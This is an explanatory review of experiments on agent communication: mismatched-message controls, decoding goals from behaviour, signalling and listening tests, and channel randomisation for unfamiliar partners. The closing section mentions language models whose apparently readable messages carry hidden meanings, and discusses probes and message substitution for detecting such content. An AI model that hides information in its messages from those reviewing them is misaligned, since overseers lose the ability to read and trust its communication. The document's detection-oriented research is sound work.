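An experiment with language models shows why mismatched messages are a necessary control. In *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a helper model write background knowledge for a multiple-choice question and a receiver model read it before answering. In the control, the receiver read a message the helper had written for a different question. These mismatched messages still changed 4% to 30% of the receiver's answers, depending on the models and the set of questions.

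With the smallest models and the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the receiver answered 110 of 299 questions correctly by itself, 126 with the helper's message, and 130 with messages about other questions. The gain of 16 questions over working alone is therefore not evidence that the message's content helped. In the other six combinations of models and questions, the receiver answered between 1 and 30 more questions correctly with the right message than with the wrong one.

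The same researchers tested a common argument that a second agent adds useful knowledge. The argument relies on an oracle that chooses the correct answer whenever the receiver gives it, either alone or with one of two kinds of message from the helper. The oracle answers many more questions correctly than the receiver alone, but it keeps every lucky change to the receiver's answers and discards every unlucky one. When the researchers replaced the real messages with mismatched messages and reordered answer options, chosen to change as many answers as the real messages did, the oracle still achieved a median of 76% of its original gain. They caution that this figure does not separate the gain due to content from the gain due to chance.

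Measures that only count how often messages change a receiver's actions have a similar weakness. Changing what the sender knows is more informative. On OpenBookQA, another question set, the receiver answered 617 of 742 questions correctly with no message and 645 with the largest helper's usual message. When that helper also saw the science fact behind each question, the receiver answered 670 correctly.

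### What an outsider can decode

Cope and McBurney (2025), in *Decoding Communications with Partial Information*, study an observer who sees a team's messages and actions but not what the agents observe. The observer knows how the environment works and assumes the agents act optimally.

Suppose a sender names a goal on a 4×4 grid and the receiver walks to it. The observer knows neither the goal nor the receiver's starting point.

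| Receiver's moves after the same message | Where the goal can be |
|---|---|
| Right, right, up | Two rightmost columns, top three rows (6 cells) |
| Left, up, up | Three leftmost columns, top two rows (6 cells) |
| Both episodes together | Third column, top two rows (2 cells) |

Each further episode with that message can rule out more cells. Checking every possibility by hand soon becomes impractical, so Cope and McBurney trained three networks to do it. The first is a policy that sees both the goal and the receiver, and learns to play well. The second predicts the next state from the current state and action. The third, the decoder, guesses the goal from the message alone and the receiver's starting point from the message and the actions. The first two networks then simulate the episode from these guesses. Training adjusts the decoder until the simulated actions match the real ones, so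 the decoder never needs to see the true goal.

On a 5×5 grid, the decoder identified 12 of the 25 goals exactly, placed another 12 within one step, and placed the last within two. Random guessing would identify one goal on average. The result also shows that Fano's lower bound on information can be loose. Every goal had its own message, so the messages carried the full 4.64 bits, but the bound calculated from 12 correct goals is only 1.26 bits.

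The conditions were favourable because the demonstrations came from the same policy that the decoder used in its simulations. A real observer would have to guess the team's strategy, and several may be optimal. For example, two equally short routes may lead to the same goal, and "go up" fits only one, while "go to tile 9" fits both. The researchers also assigned the messages themselves, used only one per episode and gave each a meaning that did not depend on context.

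The biggest obstacle to testing a trained team is the assumption that it behaves optimally. A receiver breaks that assumption if it ignores its messages or moves badly, so the code may be meaningful even if decoding fails. If decoding succeeds, the observer should repeat the procedure after reassigning messages between episodes, a control that Cope and McBurney do not report. Accuracy should then fall to chance, unless the decoder relies on something other than the link between messages and actions.

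### Strangers and scrambled channels

Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, refine Lowe and colleagues' definitions of signalling and listening. Let V be everything an agent has observed and done so far, and W a chosen part of it. The next message m signals W if

P(m | V) ≠ P(m | V without W).

In the room with four quadrants, W can be the goal. A sender that reports only the wall colour then fails the test, although it passes the original definition of positive signalling. But the refined test can miss facts that the sender sees twice. If the goal is visible at steps 1 and 2, the sender can still learn it from one observation when the other is removed, so neither counts as signalled. Researchers should remove every observation of the goal at once.

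A receiver listens with sensitivity s if its action after the real message differs from its action after at least s other messages. With four symbols, a receiver that goes to a different quadrant for each has a sensitivity of 3. One that treats two symbols as "left" and two as "right" has a sensitivity of 2. Sensitivity does not measure whether the responses are correct, so a receiver that follows wall colours can also score 3.

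Cope and Schoots used these ideas to study whether agents can agree on a code with an unfamiliar partner. Their game has three possible observations and five symbols. For three steps, a sender and a receiver see the same observations, and the sender attaches a symbol to each. Then only the sender sees an observation. It sends a symbol, and the receiver has to identify the observation.

Agents can solve this game by memorising one code during training and ignoring the first three steps, or by learning to read whatever code the sender demonstrates. Both methods work perfectly with a familiar partner, but only the second works with a new one.

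Cope and Schoots altered the channel during training to prevent memorisation. Permutation randomly renames all the symbols in each episode and keeps the new names until the episode ends. Mutation replaces individual symbols at random with a fixed probability. They then paired agents from separate training runs on an unaltered channel. They also measured how well each agent adapted to random codes, on a scale from 0 to 1.

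| Training | Sender adapts to random codes | Receiver adapts to random codes | Accuracy with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered channel | 0 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Permutation of all symbols | 0 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Mutation, probability 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Mutation, probability 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0.49 |

Agents trained on an unaltered channel did little better with unfamiliar partners than the 0.33 they would get by guessing. Permutation fixed this by teaching receivers to read any code, while senders could keep using their own. Constant mutation also made both agents adaptable, but the senders never learned to produce distinct symbols because the channel always did this for them. As a result, their code was ambiguous to the receiver when the channel was unaltered.

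High accuracy with strangers is strong evidence in this game because the receiver can learn the code only during the episode. Low accuracy is weaker evidence because a code can work well within its team and still fail with strangers, as the codes in Chauhan and Bera's sector task did.

If two runs had learned the same code with different symbols, translating one run's symbols into the other's should have restored success. The best translation Chauhan and Bera could construct left at least 77% of the gap in success between familiar and unfamiliar partners. A deliberately scrambled translation still scored 0.086 on their measure of recovery, so a small recovery is not evidence of shared meaning. In tasks where agents also move, mixed teams without a communication channel are a useful control, as in the LAMARL experiment.

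### Content that nobody looked for

A message can pass these tests and still carry something its designer did not intend. Suppose the sender in the room with four quadrants uses two symbols for each quadrant and chooses between them by whether the wall is light or dark. A probe for the goal scores 100%, and the receiver always goes to the correct quadrant. A probe for the wall's brightness would also score 100%, but a researcher would train one only if they suspected that the messages carried this information.

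Counting bits can show that a message varies in ways its intended meaning doesn't explain. If the sender uses all eight symbols equally often, a message has 3 bits of entropy, of which the goal explains 2. The remaining bit could be noise or information the designer didn't intend. The calculation is much harder when messages are made of real numbers, because 256 of them can hold far more information than any list of intended facts.

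Researchers can also decode the intended fact from each message and replace the message with a standard one that always stands for that fact. If reward falls, the team was probably using other content in the original messages, provided the decoding was accurate and the receiver is familiar with the standard messages. If reward stays the same, any other content made no difference in the episodes tested, though it might in rarer ones. Cope and McBurney describe earlier work on language models whose messages appear readable but carry hidden meanings, and suggest that decoding from behaviour might help to uncover those meanings. Their own experiment did not include hidden meanings.

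A reconstruction loss near zero also does not show that teammates use the message, only that the decoder trained alongside the sender can recover the target. Cope and Schoots combined mutation with losses that trained senders to repeat the symbols they had demonstrated and receivers to interpret symbols as demonstrated. Agents could satisfy both losses by memorising a single code, without learning anything from the demonstration. Without mutation, agents trained with these losses settled on fixed codes and did worse with strangers than agents trained at any other mutation rate.
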